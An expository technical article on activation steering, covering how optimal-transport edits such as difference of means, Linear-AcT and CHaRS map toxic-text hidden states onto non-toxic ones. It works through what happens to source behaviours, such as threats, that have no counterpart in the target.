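# What activation edits do when source behaviors have no counterpart in the target

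## How activation edits map one distribution onto another

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the intermediate vectors it computes, while leaving its weights unchanged. Researchers usually work out the edit in advance from a few hundred or a few thousand example texts. Many of these edits use a method from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics, to move the distribution of vectors produced by unwanted text so that it matches the distribution produced by acceptable text. This causes problems when the first distribution contains something with no equivalent in the second, because the method still has to map it somewhere.

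### Hidden states and the two sets

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector called the token's hidden state, or activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 2,304 numbers. An activation edit replaces a hidden state x with another vector before it reaches the next layer. Everything the model computes afterward, including the next word, depends on the edited vector.

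Fitting an edit requires a source set of text, which shows the behavior to move away from, and a target set, which shows what the result should resemble. Toxicity mitigation is the usual test case. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) took 2,000 comments labeled toxic as the source and 2,000 comments without any toxicity label as the target, ran them through the model and recorded the hidden states at one layer. Each comment yields one hidden state per token, so Makarov also had to decide whether to use the average over a comment, its last token, or up to 16 separate tokens as data points. The last option gave about 30,000 vectors per set. The choice matters because the edit later acts on single tokens, even if it was fitted only to averages of whole comments.

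An edit moves a state x by a vector d(x), called the displacement. A strength setting α scales the displacement, so the model continues with x + α·d(x). At α = 0 the state is unchanged, and at α = 1 it moves by the full fitted displacement. Experimenters often set α above 1.

### The pushforward condition and the cheapest way to meet it

Write μ for the distribution of source states, ν for the distribution of target states and T for the function that carries a state to its new position. The requirement that the moved cloud coincide with the target cloud is the pushforward condition,

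T#μ = ν.

An edit T maps the source distribution μ onto the target distribution ν when, for every region B, ν(B) = μ({x : T(x) ∈ B}). That is, the share of target states in any region equals the share of source states that T moves into it. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) explain in *Computational Optimal Transport* that, for a finite sample, pushing a distribution forward moves each point without changing its weight. Full matching means fitting an edit so that it meets the condition above.

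Matching the target distribution doesn't determine which source state goes to which target state. Suppose there is one coordinate, with source states at 0 and 1 and target states at 10 and 11. Sending 0 to 10 and 1 to 11 satisfies the condition, but so does sending 0 to 11 and 1 to 10. Optimal transport uses the pairing with the lowest cost, normally the squared distance that states travel. The average cost is 100 for the first pairing and 101 for the second, so it uses the first. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes steering as moving one activation distribution onto another at minimal cost while disturbing unrelated reasoning as little as possible. However, the calculation doesn't measure reasoning and instead uses the distance states travel as a proxy for how much the edit disturbs it.

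A function must send each state to a single place, and sometimes no function can meet the condition. This always happens when the target has more distinct points than the source. The standard way out is a plan, also known as a coupling, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a relaxation that can split the mass at one point among several destinations. ("Mass" here is simply share of the distribution.) For groups of states, a plan is a table of nonnegative numbers πᵢⱼ, each giving the mass that source group i sends to target group j. Every row must sum to the source group's share pᵢ, and every column to the target group's share qⱼ. Here is a plan for two source groups, centered at 0 and 4, and two target groups, centered at 10 and 13:

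| | Target group at 10 | Target group at 13 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source group at 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Source group at 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Column sum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The first source group is too large to fit in either target group, so it has to split. This plan minimizes the sum of πᵢⱼ·cᵢⱼ over all tables with the same row and column sums, where cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the centers of groups i and j. The minimum is 112.5.

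Exact plans are slow to compute for large samples, since the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. Most steering work that uses plans therefore solves an entropic version, which minimizes

Σ πᵢⱼcᵢⱼ − εH(π), with H(π) = −Σ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ.

The entropy H is larger when a plan spreads its mass over more cells. A small ε gives a sharp plan close to the exact optimum, and increasing ε blurs the plan toward πᵢⱼ = pᵢqⱼ, which spreads each source group over all target groups in proportion to their sizes. The usual algorithm, Sinkhorn's, starts from the table exp(−cᵢⱼ/ε) and alternately rescales its rows and columns until they have the required sums. The entropy term changes where mass goes but not how much of a group must leave, because the row and column sums are the same for every ε.

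A plan is not yet an edit, since a model cannot continue with a hidden state that is partly in one place and partly in another. The remedy is to average. Each source group i, with center sᵢ, gets the destination

bᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼtⱼ,

where the tⱼ are the target centers, and its displacement is Dᵢ = bᵢ − sᵢ. In the example the group at 0 goes to (0.50·10 + 0.25·13)/0.75 = 11, a displacement of 11, and the group at 4 goes to 13, a displacement of 9. But no target group sits at 11, and nothing at all now arrives at 10, where half of the target mass lies. The plan met the pushforward condition and the averaged map does not. *Rates of Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps using Plug-in Estimators* (2021) makes the general point: this averaging, the barycentric projection, need not produce a transport map.

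### Difference of means

The simplest edit, difference of means (DiM), adds one fixed vector Δ = m′ − m to every hidden state, where m is the source mean and m′ is the target mean. This moves the source mean onto the target mean but leaves the distribution's shape unchanged, including its spread, its correlations and any clusters. If the source and target distributions differ only in their means, as two Gaussians with equal covariance do, the shift satisfies the pushforward condition and is also the optimal map. Otherwise, it matches only the means. Peyré and Cuturi write the squared transport distance between two distributions as ‖Δ‖² plus the squared distance between them after both are centered at zero. DiM at full strength removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged.

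There is a good argument for matching only the means. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that, of the affine edits (a linear transformation plus a shift) that make the two means equal, the plain shift changes the source states least in mean squared distance. This is because the displacements have to average to Δ, and for a fixed average, their mean squared length is smallest when they are all the same. Equal means are also necessary and sufficient to stop a linear classifier from telling edited source states from target states better than chance, though a nonlinear classifier may still be able to.

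### Linear-AcT: shifting and rescaling each coordinate

In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) proposed Activation Transport (AcT), which goes beyond the shift. It treats each coordinate of the hidden state as a separate one-dimensional problem. In one dimension, the optimal map pairs values by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Storing the full map for every coordinate would take too much memory, so the practical version, Linear-AcT, fits a straight line to the paired values.

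Let a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ be the sorted source values of one coordinate and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ the sorted target values, with means ā and b̄. Linear-AcT chooses the slope ω and intercept β that minimize

Σᵢ (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = b̄ − ωā. Substituting this back leaves Σᵢ ((bᵢ − b̄) − ω(aᵢ − ā))², and setting its derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

ω = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)².

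The denominator of the slope should be the source's spread, as in the conference version. Rodríguez and colleagues' 2024 preprint uses the target's spread instead, and the resulting slope does not minimize the stated sum. For example, if every target value is twice its source value, the slope should be 2, but the preprint's formula gives ½.

Linear-AcT matches the mean of each coordinate exactly. The slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations (target over source) times the correlation r between the sorted lists, so the edited coordinate has r times the target's standard deviation. Since r reaches 1 only when the two distributions have the same shape, the variance is generally a little too small. Linear-AcT is worse at matching correlations between coordinates. For example, if two coordinates rise together in toxic text and move oppositely in non-toxic text, but each has the same distribution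 in both sets, Linear-AcT leaves them unchanged.

Rodríguez and colleagues fit these maps one layer at a time, running the model with the earlier edits applied before fitting the next, because an edit at one layer changes the input to later layers. For removal tasks, such as removing toxicity, they also change only activation values within the range of the data used for fitting.

### Matching the full covariance

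To match correlations as well, an edit has to mix coordinates. Singh and colleagues repeated their least-squares question with a second constraint, that the edited source states have the target's covariance as well as its mean. With C and C′ for the source and target covariance matrices, the solution is

T(x) = m′ + A(x − m), with A = C^(−½) (C^½ C′ C^½)^½ C^(−½).

The edited states have covariance ACA, which multiplies out to C′, so the constraint holds. The same formula is the optimal transport map between two Gaussians. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so in that case the edit matches the whole distribution. When the hidden states are not Gaussian, the edit matches only the mean and covariance, and a second cluster or a long tail in the source generally survives in stretched form. When the covariances are equal, A is the identity and the map reduces to DiM.

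The matrix A is hard to estimate. For Gemma-2-2B, it has about 5.3 million entries, whereas Linear-AcT uses two numbers per coordinate. 2,000 averaged comments cannot determine A, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer vectors than coordinates has no inverse. Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models*, handles such cases by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* later applied the approach to language models that do not write from left to right, fitting an affine map that matches the same two moments.

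### CHaRS: pairing clusters

All the edits so far apply one affine rule everywhere. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, object that a concept may occupy several regions of the space, each needing its own move. Toxic comments, for instance, include threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups. Their method, CHaRS, starts from a model of each set as a mixture of Gaussians and then simplifies until it is cheap enough to run:

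1. Split the source states and the target states into clusters with k-means, and record each cluster's center and share.
2. Compute an entropic plan between the clusters, with squared distances between centers as costs.
3. For each pair of clusters, take the shift from source center to target center. The full theory would use a covariance-matching map for each pair, but covariances estimated within clusters are noisy, so CHaRS assumes them equal.
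4. Average the shifts by the plan, which gives each source cluster a displacement Dᵢ.
5. For a new hidden state x, blend the displacements with routing weights wᵢ(x) that grow with the size of the cluster and its nearness to x.

The last step is necessary because a plan covers only the points or clusters it was fitted on. *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps* (2021) notes the same limitation for averaged plans between samples. The routing's bandwidth affects how sharply it can single out a cluster. In Makarov's analysis, at the bandwidth used in the released CHaRS code, one cluster among the nearer half can outweigh another by a factor of at most about 2.7, before accounting for cluster sizes. At a tenth of that bandwidth, the maximum factor is about 22,000.

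Abdullaev and colleagues constrain the row sums of the entropic plan to equal the cluster shares, so once Sinkhorn's algorithm has converged, every source cluster sends out its full share of mass, however far away the nearest target cluster is. This contradicts their suggestion that a poorly matched cluster sends out little mass and so gets less weight in the blend.

Makarov proved from those sums that, under any plan, the displacements weighted by the source clusters' shares average to DiM. In the small table above, this average is 0.75·11 + 0.25·9 = 10.5, which equals the target mean of 11.5 minus the source mean of 1. A plan can only redistribute DiM among the clusters, and CHaRS departs from DiM only for states whose routing weights differ from the cluster shares. With the default settings for toxicity, the weights differ little from the shares, and the average displacement stays within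 3% of DiM. It is uncertain whether toxic hidden states form distinct regions at all. The clusters that Abdullaev and colleagues display come from harmful instructions, and Makarov did not test whether toxic states also form clusters.

At full strength, then, the edits compare as follows.

| Edit | What it matches in general | When it matches the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| DiM | Mean | The target is a shifted copy of the source |
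| Linear-AcT | Mean; each coordinate's variance approximately | The target is the source shifted and stretched along each coordinate |
| Full-covariance map | Mean and covariance | Both are Gaussian, or differ only by a map of this form |
| CHaRS | Mean, approximately; the plan also matches cluster shares, but the averaged map need not | No general guarantee |

### The case for matching distributions

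A constant shift is the smallest edit that equalizes the means, but Rodríguez and colleagues argue that it can carry states outside the range the model normally sees, and that models are brittle there. Take a coordinate whose source values have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and whose target values have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A source state at 4 is unremarkable, two standard deviations above its mean. DiM moves it to 9, four standard deviations above the target mean, where states from non-toxic text almost never fall. A linear map with slope ½ moves it to 7, which is as ordinary among target states as 4 was among source states. Rodríguez and colleagues found that toxic and non-toxic sentences do have different spreads in Gemma-2-2B. Apple adds, in a summary of the method for general readers, that such errors can compound because each layer works on the previous layer's output.

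Their other argument concerns the strength setting. AcT places the edited state at (1 − λ)x + λT(x), with λ between 0 and 1, so λ = 1 means the state has reached its fitted destination. Methods that multiply a fixed vector have no such stopping point, and their users search for a good value for each model. The formula is the same as x + α·d(x) with α = λ, but AcT adds a reason to stop at 1. Above 1, there is no longer that reason to expect target-like states from any edit in the table, yet toxicity experiments do use higher values. Makarov's largest gains over DiM came at α = 3.

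The argument about range seems sound, but it applies only partly to Linear-AcT, because a vector can be ordinary in each coordinate and still be a combination that the model never produces. The argument also concerns only the distribution as a whole. T#μ = ν guarantees that the edited states, taken together, are distributed like states from non-toxic text, but not that the hidden state of a particular threat will be moved near states that mean anything close to what the threat was about.

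## What it means for a behavior to have a counterpart

A toxicity edit might have to handle both an insulting question, such as "so why would anyone believe this moron?", and a threat to come to someone's house and hurt them. Replacing "this moron" with "this person" makes the question civil and keeps its point. No such replacement works for the threat, because the promise of harm is both its content and what makes it toxic. A set of non-toxic comments may therefore contain an equivalent of the question but not of the threat. There are at least three ways to define "equivalent", and the same comment can have an equivalent under one definition but not another.

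### Three candidate definitions

Under the simplest definition, a region of source states has a counterpart if enough target states lie within some chosen distance of it. This can be checked from the hidden states alone, and it suits optimal transport, which also uses distances between states. But the difference in behavior adds to that distance. Suppose one coordinate of a hidden state tracks content and another tracks toxicity. The question about the moron is at (0, 10), civil versions of it are at (0, 0), and a calm discussion of the history of a slur is at (6, 6). The civil versions are 10 away and the discussion only about 7.2, so the nearest target states have the wrong content. Adding DiM to the source states before measuring might help, but then the test would depend on one of the edits it is meant to evaluate.

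Distance is even less informative for single tokens. Makarov grouped the tokens of toxic comments into 32 clusters and found that most of the largest are clusters of function words and other frequent words. The word "the" in a threat probably has close neighbors among the tokens of non-toxic comments, whatever the threat is about.

A categorical definition sorts texts by topic or by speech act (what the writer is doing, such as asking, thanking or threatening) instead of using distances. A source category has a counterpart if the same category occurs in the target, but the answer depends on how one draws the categories. For example, some non-toxic comments discuss murder cases, so a death threat has a counterpart among them if the categories are topics, but not if they are speech acts.

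The counterfactual definition requires the same text with only the behavior changed. This is the standard in research on text detoxification, the task of rewriting toxic sentences. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) distinguishes that task, which requires keeping the non-toxic meaning, from controllable generation, where any non-toxic continuation of a prompt is acceptable.

The following constructed cases show where the definitions part ways.

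| Source text | What the target contains | Geometric | Categorical | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing about a broken computer | The same complaint without swearing, nearby | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question about "this moron" | The same question about "this person", far away | No | Yes | Yes |
| Death threat | Discussions of murder cases, nearby | Yes | By topic yes, by speech act no | No |
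| "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" | Civil questions to other users, nearby | Yes | Yes | No |

### The counterfactual definition made exact

From here on, "counterpart" has the counterfactual sense. The concern is what happens to the meaning of a text when an edit moves its hidden states, and distances and category labels are only proxies for meaning. To apply the definition, one has to list the properties that the edit should preserve. A target region B is then a counterpart of a source group A if

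1. the texts behind B lack the behavior,
2. they agree with the texts behind A in every property on the list, and
3. B has a positive share of the target distribution, ν(B) > 0.

The unmatched mass is the total share of the source groups that have no counterpart:

u = Σ pᵢ, summed over groups i without a counterpart.

Suppose a source set is 60% ordinary remarks with swearing, 25% insults attached to some other point, 12% pure insults and 3% threats. If only the first two groups have counterparts in the target, the share without counterparts is u = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

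The list of properties that must stay the same depends on the behavior. For a toxicity edit, it would include the claims a comment makes and whom they concern. A truthfulness edit moves false answers toward true ones, so it has to change the claim, and its list can include only such things as the question, the subject and the language. Without a list, "the same text with only the behavior changed" has no definite meaning for truthfulness.

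Condition 3 requires the target to contain civil versions. It isn't enough that somebody could write them, and people seldom do so unprompted. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, paid crowd workers to write civil versions of toxic sentences because such pairs do not occur naturally. They suspect, but did not test, that these rewrites differ in vocabulary and syntax from non-toxic comments written from scratch, much as translations differ from original texts.

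This standard is arguably too strict for steering if the operator wants only a low toxicity score. Toxicity experiments typically score a model's continuation of a prompt, and a bland change of subject scores as well as a civil version with the same content. But an operator who also wants the model to stay on the subject needs the edit to preserve content, so it matters whether the target has anything with that content.

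### Insults, threats and a maths question

ParaDetox comes closest to a large test of the counterfactual definition. Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources and asked three workers to rewrite each sentence, removing the offense but keeping the meaning. Workers could decline because the text was meaningless, because it was not offensive, or because "removing the offense will change the meaning". Other workers then checked the rewrites for meaning and remaining toxicity. Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 (60%) had at least one acceptable rewrite.

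The remaining 40% includes meaningless sentences, sentences that workers found inoffensive and bad rewrites, so it is not an estimate of unmatched mass. Workers produced acceptable rewrites for 71% of the Reddit sentences and 66% of the Twitter sentences, but only 44% of those from Jigsaw, a collection of labeled comments. Deleting or replacing common swear words made up between 22% and 30% of the edits to the Reddit and Twitter sentences but about 3% of the edits to the Jigsaw ones. Toxicity in the Jigsaw sentences seems to depend less on single words that a writer can swap. This is a problem for steering, because Makarov's source set also comes from Jigsaw.

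Whether an insult has a counterpart depends on whether the sentence says anything apart from the insult. In "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty", the insult is incidental to a claim, and a worker changed "idiots" to "people". A sentence whose whole point is that someone is an idiot or a psychopath has nothing left once the insult is gone, and no worker could rewrite the one in the sample. Logacheva and colleagues explain that the content of such sentences is offensive as well as the form. The same reasoning applies to threats. "I'm angry that you deleted my edit" might preserve the grievance behind a threat, but it drops the threatened harm. The threat therefore has no counterpart if the harm is on the list of properties to preserve, though it may have one if only the grievance is listed.

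Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *DetoxLLM*, call this problem non-detoxifiability, meaning that nobody can make the text non-toxic without altering its meaning. Their system rewrites such a text anyway, and a separate classifier warns the user if the rewrite no longer means the same as the original. *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, a page about the ParaDetox project, suggests that the sentences the workers declined could also be used to train a classifier that predicts whether a new sentence can be detoxified. Either classifier could help estimate unmatched mass in a source set, although it would test only whether a civil version can exist, not whether the target contains one.

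Both would depend on the judgment of the people who labeled the data. Some ParaDetox workers replaced neutral words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms, apparently because they considered the subject itself offensive. To a rewriter with that view, a factual sentence about a murder has no non-toxic version that keeps its content. So even with an agreed list of properties, it is somewhat unclear which source behaviors lack a counterpart.

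Suppose a truthfulness edit is fitted with false answers to trivia questions as the source set and true answers as the target set, and a user then asks the steered model to solve an equation. The edit will still move the request's hidden states, because its formula applies to any vector. But the request is out of scope rather than unmatched, because it belongs to neither set and unmatched mass is a share of the source distribution. This calls for detecting such requests while the model runs, rather than pairing source and target differently. If the source set did include wrong solutions to equations, they would be in scope, and the correct solutions would be their counterparts.

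### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

A source category can be absent from the target. Makarov's target set contains only comments with no toxicity label, and one of the Jigsaw labels marks threats. The target therefore has no threats, apart from labeling mistakes, and collecting more comments by the same rule would not add any. The rule shows only that the category is missing, but threats also lack a counterpart in the counterfactual sense because no non-toxic comment has their content. A missing category and a missing counterpart usually occur together when the categories describe content in enough detail. "Insult" is too broad a category for this, since the target has no insults but contains civil versions of many of them.

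A category can also occur in both sets but in different proportions. Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, give an example with 100 instances of class A and 10,000 of class B in the source, and the reverse in the target. In a toxicity set, remarks aimed at another user might make up 60% of the source and 10% of the target. If each kind of remark has a civil version in the target, the unmatched mass is zero. Full matching will still pair some of these remarks with civil remarks of a different kind, because the target has too few equivalents rather than none.

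Regions can also coincide but have different meanings. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compared the hidden states of malicious prompts with those of cleaned versions that had the same structure but harmless content. In plots for three models, the two groups clustered similarly. The plots use principal component analysis, which shows only the few directions in which the data vary most, so the groups may be well separated in other directions. Still, the result is a reason not to infer shared meaning from closeness. If the states of a threat overlap with those of a similarly worded promise to help, the transport cost between them is small and the pairing looks excellent, even though the threat has no counterpart.

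Finally, a counterpart may exist in the target population but not in the sample used for fitting. If it has a share q of the population, the probability that n randomly chosen comments include no example of it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nq).

In a sample of 2,000 comments, a counterpart that makes up one comment in a thousand is missing about 13.5% of the time, and one that makes up one in five thousand is missing about 67% of the time. Even when the sample includes one or two examples, a clustered edit may not use them. The released CHaRS code for toxicity forms four clusters, and k-means will normally merge such a small group with a larger one. More data or more clusters would help here, but neither would help with a threat. A researcher who doesn't read the texts can't tell the two cases apart, because both show a group of source states with no suitable target cluster.

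### The same problem in domain adaptation

Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related problem, domain adaptation, for years. Wilson and Cook describe it as learning from labeled data in a source domain to perform well in a different but related target domain. In one of their examples, the source is synthetic street images, which are easy to produce with labels, and the target is real street images, which took about an hour and a half each to label by hand. Many methods align the distributions of the two domains, which makes it unclear what to do with a class that only one domain has.

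In steering, the behavior corresponds to the domain and the content to the class. Toxic and non-toxic text are then two domains, and "complaint about a broken computer" is a class that can occur in both. The comparison is imperfect because domain adaptation normally aims to train a classifier with a fixed list of classes, so two examples match if they share a class. This agrees with the counterfactual definition only when the classes capture all the properties that the edit should preserve.

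Cₛ is the set of source classes and Cₜ is the set of target classes. Classes in both sets are called common, and classes in only one are called private. *Universal Domain Adaptation in Ordinal Regression* (2021) distinguishes cases by which of the two sets, if any, have private classes, and each case has an analogue in steering.

| Case | Private to source | Private to target | Steering example |
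|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set | None | None | The toxic sentences that ParaDetox workers could rewrite, with their rewrites as the target |
| Partial | Some | None | All 21,000 toxic sentences, with the same rewrites as the target |
| Open-set | None | Some | The rewritable sentences, with their rewrites and unrelated civil comments as the target |
| Partial and open-set combined | Some | Some | Jigsaw comments labeled toxic, with unlabeled comments as the target |

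"Open set" has two meanings in this literature. According to *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020), the original setting allowed both the source and the target to have private classes, and a later version allowed them only in the target. The table uses the later meaning.

Unmatched mass arises when the source has private classes, so partial domain adaptation is the simplest setting for studying it. Chen, Ren and Yan (2025) call these private classes outlier classes in *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation*. They study this setting because researchers want to transfer what a model has learned from a large labeled collection to a smaller one, and the larger collection usually has extra classes. Toxicity steering has a similar imbalance because the rule that keeps toxic comments out of the target also removes some content completely.

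Real steering data most likely belong in the last row of the table. Threats are private to the source, thank-you notes are probably private to the target, or nearly so, and the fitting procedure has no list of which content is common to both. *Universal Domain Adaptation* (You et al., 2019) introduced a setting for this situation, in which a method has no prior knowledge of how the two label sets overlap. The method must classify a target example if its class is common to both sets and mark it "unknown" otherwise. "Universal" refers to this lack of prior knowledge, not to a further kind of overlap. Most activation edits have no equivalent of the "unknown" answer.

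You and colleagues measure overlap by commonness, the number of common classes divided by the number of classes in either domain:

ξ = |Cₛ ∩ Cₜ| / |Cₛ ∪ Cₜ|.

*Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) also describes each problem by the shares of classes private to the source and to the target. These shares count every class equally, whereas unmatched mass weights classes by size. The source in the earlier example had four groups, two of them with counterparts. If the target has those two plus thank-you notes, there are five classes in all. Commonness and the share private to the source are then both 2/5, but the unmatched mass is only 0.15. The mass is more relevant for an edit fitted by transport, because a transport plan moves shares of the distribution rather than classes.

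### Whether behaviors form clusters

Calculating unmatched mass requires dividing the source set into groups. CHaRS does this with k-means, but there is little evidence that the resulting clusters correspond to forms of the behavior.

Abdullaev and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence, both based on the hidden state at the last token of harmful instructions. One is a set of plots for two models, with points colored by k-means cluster. But k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, even from a single smooth cloud of points, and the coloring makes any such division look tidy. The other is a table of ten clusters from Gemma2-9B-Instruct, with example instructions and labels that people added after seeing the clusters.

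The examples look more alike within clusters than between them, but often in wording rather than subject. All four examples in the cluster labeled as theft and fraud planning begin with "Outline a". Stealing credit card details appears both in that cluster and in one labeled as harmful products and media, where three of the four examples begin with "Create a". These are only a few representative instructions per cluster, so the pattern may be weaker in the full data. But it fits what *False Sense of Security* found, that malicious prompts and their cleaned versions cluster similarly, which the paper attributes to structure having more influence than meaning.

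There is less evidence for toxicity. Makarov did not check for distinct regions, but some of the study's measurements are relevant. When Makarov averaged the hidden states over each comment and formed four clusters, the centers lay close together compared with their distance from any single token. For a typical token, the squared distances to the four centers differed by at most about a quarter of their median. When Makarov clustered individual tokens instead, the clusters sorted words largely by their role in the text, not by the topic of the comment. Profanity and slurs did form their own clusters. That division is real, but it is between kinds of words, so a threat made entirely of ordinary words would not fall into those clusters.

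*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained a linear classifier on GPT-2's hidden states to recognize toxic comments, then searched the model's weights for vectors pointing in a similar direction and found several that promote toxicity. Finding several vectors does not imply that there are clusters, because a continuous distribution can also vary along many directions.

A better test would compare how well k clusters fit the real hidden states with how well they fit artificial data from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. It should also check whether the clusters agree with human labels, fixed before the clustering, for threats, insults and so on. CHaRS depends heavily on the result, although the definition of a counterpart does not, since people can sort the texts by reading them. If threats are scattered among clusters that consist mostly of other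 comments, each threat gets roughly the displacement that suits its neighbors. An edit that works only with clusters then cannot treat threats differently, even if its designer knows they have no counterpart.

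## Why full matching must send every behavior somewhere

The fitting procedure matches two clouds of hidden states, treating a threat like any other point in the source cloud. A researcher can find that the threats have no counterpart by reading the source comments, but the procedure doesn't use that information. Because full matching gives every source point a destination, it sends the threats to states that belong to other behaviors.

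### The argument from conservation of mass

Four premises are enough:

1. The source and target distributions each have total mass 1.
2. The edit or plan gives a destination to all of the source mass.
3. Each target region receives exactly its own share, and no mass arrives anywhere else.
4. A share u > 0 of the source has no counterpart in the target.

Full matching therefore sends the unmatched mass to target regions whose texts differ from the source texts in at least one property that the edit should preserve. This mass also fills a share u of the target, leaving only 1 − u for behaviors that have counterparts.

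Total mass is 1 on both sides because fitting uses shares rather than counts. If threats are left out of the target set, the shares of the remaining comments still add up to 1. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) notes that a pushforward preserves total mass, so no mass can disappear in the move. A function has a value at every source state, and a plan's rows must sum to the source shares, so neither can skip a group. The third premise is the pushforward condition itself. For finite samples, the same textbook uses this condition to show that every moved point must land on a target point, because otherwise the moved distribution would have mass where the target has none.

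*Computational Optimal Transport* illustrates transport plans with warehouses and factories. An operator must ship all the raw material in the warehouses, and each factory needs a fixed quantity. Suppose one warehouse holds a material no factory can use. The operator still has to ship it, and each ton takes up part of a factory's quota that usable material could have filled.

Researchers in optimal transport know this problem as sensitivity to outliers. Fatras (2022), in *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers*, traces it to the constraints on row and column sums, which force a plan to move every sample. In a two-dimensional demonstration with 75 points per set, exact transport moved all 10 outliers. Yoon, Choi and Choi (2026), in *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps*, add that a few outliers distort the map more when the sample is small. A missing category has the same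 effect as an outlier. *Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport* (2025) tested batches in which one of twelve classes was absent from the target. Classical transport still sent that class's full source mass, which could only go to target samples of other classes.

Unmatched behaviors can be ordinary members of the source set, unlike the rare, corrupted, distant data that the word "outlier" suggests. Threats and pure insults, for example, are ordinary in a toxic source set and may lie close to the target. Fatras divides outliers into those farther from the target than the clean source samples and those nearer to it, such as dog images mislabeled as wolves when the task is to move wolves onto dogs. The argument from mass applies to both kinds because it doesn't depend on distance.

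The link between location and meaning also depends on the assumption that the model processes a moved state much like the states already at its destination. This is reasonable because later layers compute from the vectors they receive and have no separate record of where those vectors were before the edit. But layers before the edit still process the original words, and an imperfect map can leave traces of those words in the moved state, so in a real model the meaning is probably only partly lost.

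### A worked example on a line

Suppose a single coordinate separates three kinds of toxic comment in the source. Complaints with swearing (A) are at 0 and make up 50% of the source, insulting questions (B) are at 4 and make up 30%, and threats (U) are at 10 and make up 20%. The target is half civil complaints (A′), at 1, and half civil questions (B′), at 5. A and B should each move by +1. U has no counterpart in the target, so no move is right for it, and leaving it in place seems the natural default.

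On a line, sorting both sides and filling the target from left to right gives an optimal plan. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* proves this for any cost that is a convex function of the difference between two positions, including distance and squared distance. Here A fills A′, B fills 0.3 of the 0.5 at B′, and U fills the remaining 0.2. A and B each move by +1, and U moves by −5. The average squared distance is 0.5·1 + 0.3·1 + 0.2·25 = 5.8, and the threats (U) contribute 5 of that.

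DiM uses only the means, 3.2 for the source and 3 for the target, so it moves everything by −0.2. Linear-AcT fits a least-squares line to the sorted pairs, with a slope of 6.4/14.56, or about 0.44, and an intercept of about 1.59. The table gives each group's new position, with its displacement in brackets.

| Source group | Right position | Optimal transport | DiM | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
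| A at 0, share 0.5 | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) | −0.2 (−0.2) | 1.59 (+1.59) |
| B at 4, share 0.3 | 5 (+1) | 5 (+1) | 3.8 (−0.2) | 3.35 (−0.65) |
| U at 10, share 0.2 | None | 5 (−5) | 9.8 (−0.2) | 5.99 (−4.01) |

DiM moves A and B in the wrong direction. Linear-AcT moves A too far and B backward, leaving B in the gap between 1 and 5, where the target has no data. Optimal transport moves both correctly, and its only error is on the threats.

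If the operator doesn't mind what a threat turns into as long as the result is civil, the optimal plan looks like a success. But it depends on B′ having 0.2 more mass than B needs, which happens to equal the threats' share.

### How unmatched mass displaces other behaviors

Change the target shares to 0.6 for civil complaints and 0.4 for civil questions, and leave everything else alone. A fills 0.5 of A′, which leaves 0.1 to fill, and the next mass from the left is B. So the plan sends a third of B to A′ and the other two thirds to B′, where it joins all of U. The average destination of B is

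(0.1·1 + 0.2·5)/0.3 ≈ 3.67,

a displacement of −0.33. The insulting questions have a perfectly good counterpart, but on average they now move away from it.

There was room to avoid this, since B′ has a share of 0.4 and B needs only 0.3. A plan could keep A and B whole and split the threats equally between A′ and B′. It would satisfy every row and column sum, but at a cost of 11.4 instead of 6.6. To see why, compare the two destinations for a state at x. Going to A′ rather than B′ adds

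(x − 1)² − (x − 5)² = 8x − 24

to its squared distance. That is 8 for B and 56 for U. Some mass has to fill the last tenth of A′, and using B is cheaper, so the threats keep the place that B should have had.

The threats don't have to be far away for this to happen. At 4.5, they would be only half a unit from B′, so a check for distant outliers would miss them. But the extra cost of sending them to A′ would be 12, still more than the 8 for B, so B's displacement would again be −0.33. If the threats were at 3, they would fill the space at A′, and B would move correctly.

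The calculation carries over to hidden states with thousands of coordinates. With target centers a′ and b′, the extra squared distance is

‖x − a′‖² − ‖x − b′‖² = 2x·(b′ − a′) + ‖a′‖² − ‖b′‖²,

so only the position of x along the direction from a′ to b′ matters. A group of threats can be remote in every other direction and still displace B, provided that it lies farther than B along this one.

The target shares determine how badly full matching affects the matched groups. The next table lists the average displacements under the optimal plan, together with DiM.

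| Target shares, A′ / B′ | A | B | U | DiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
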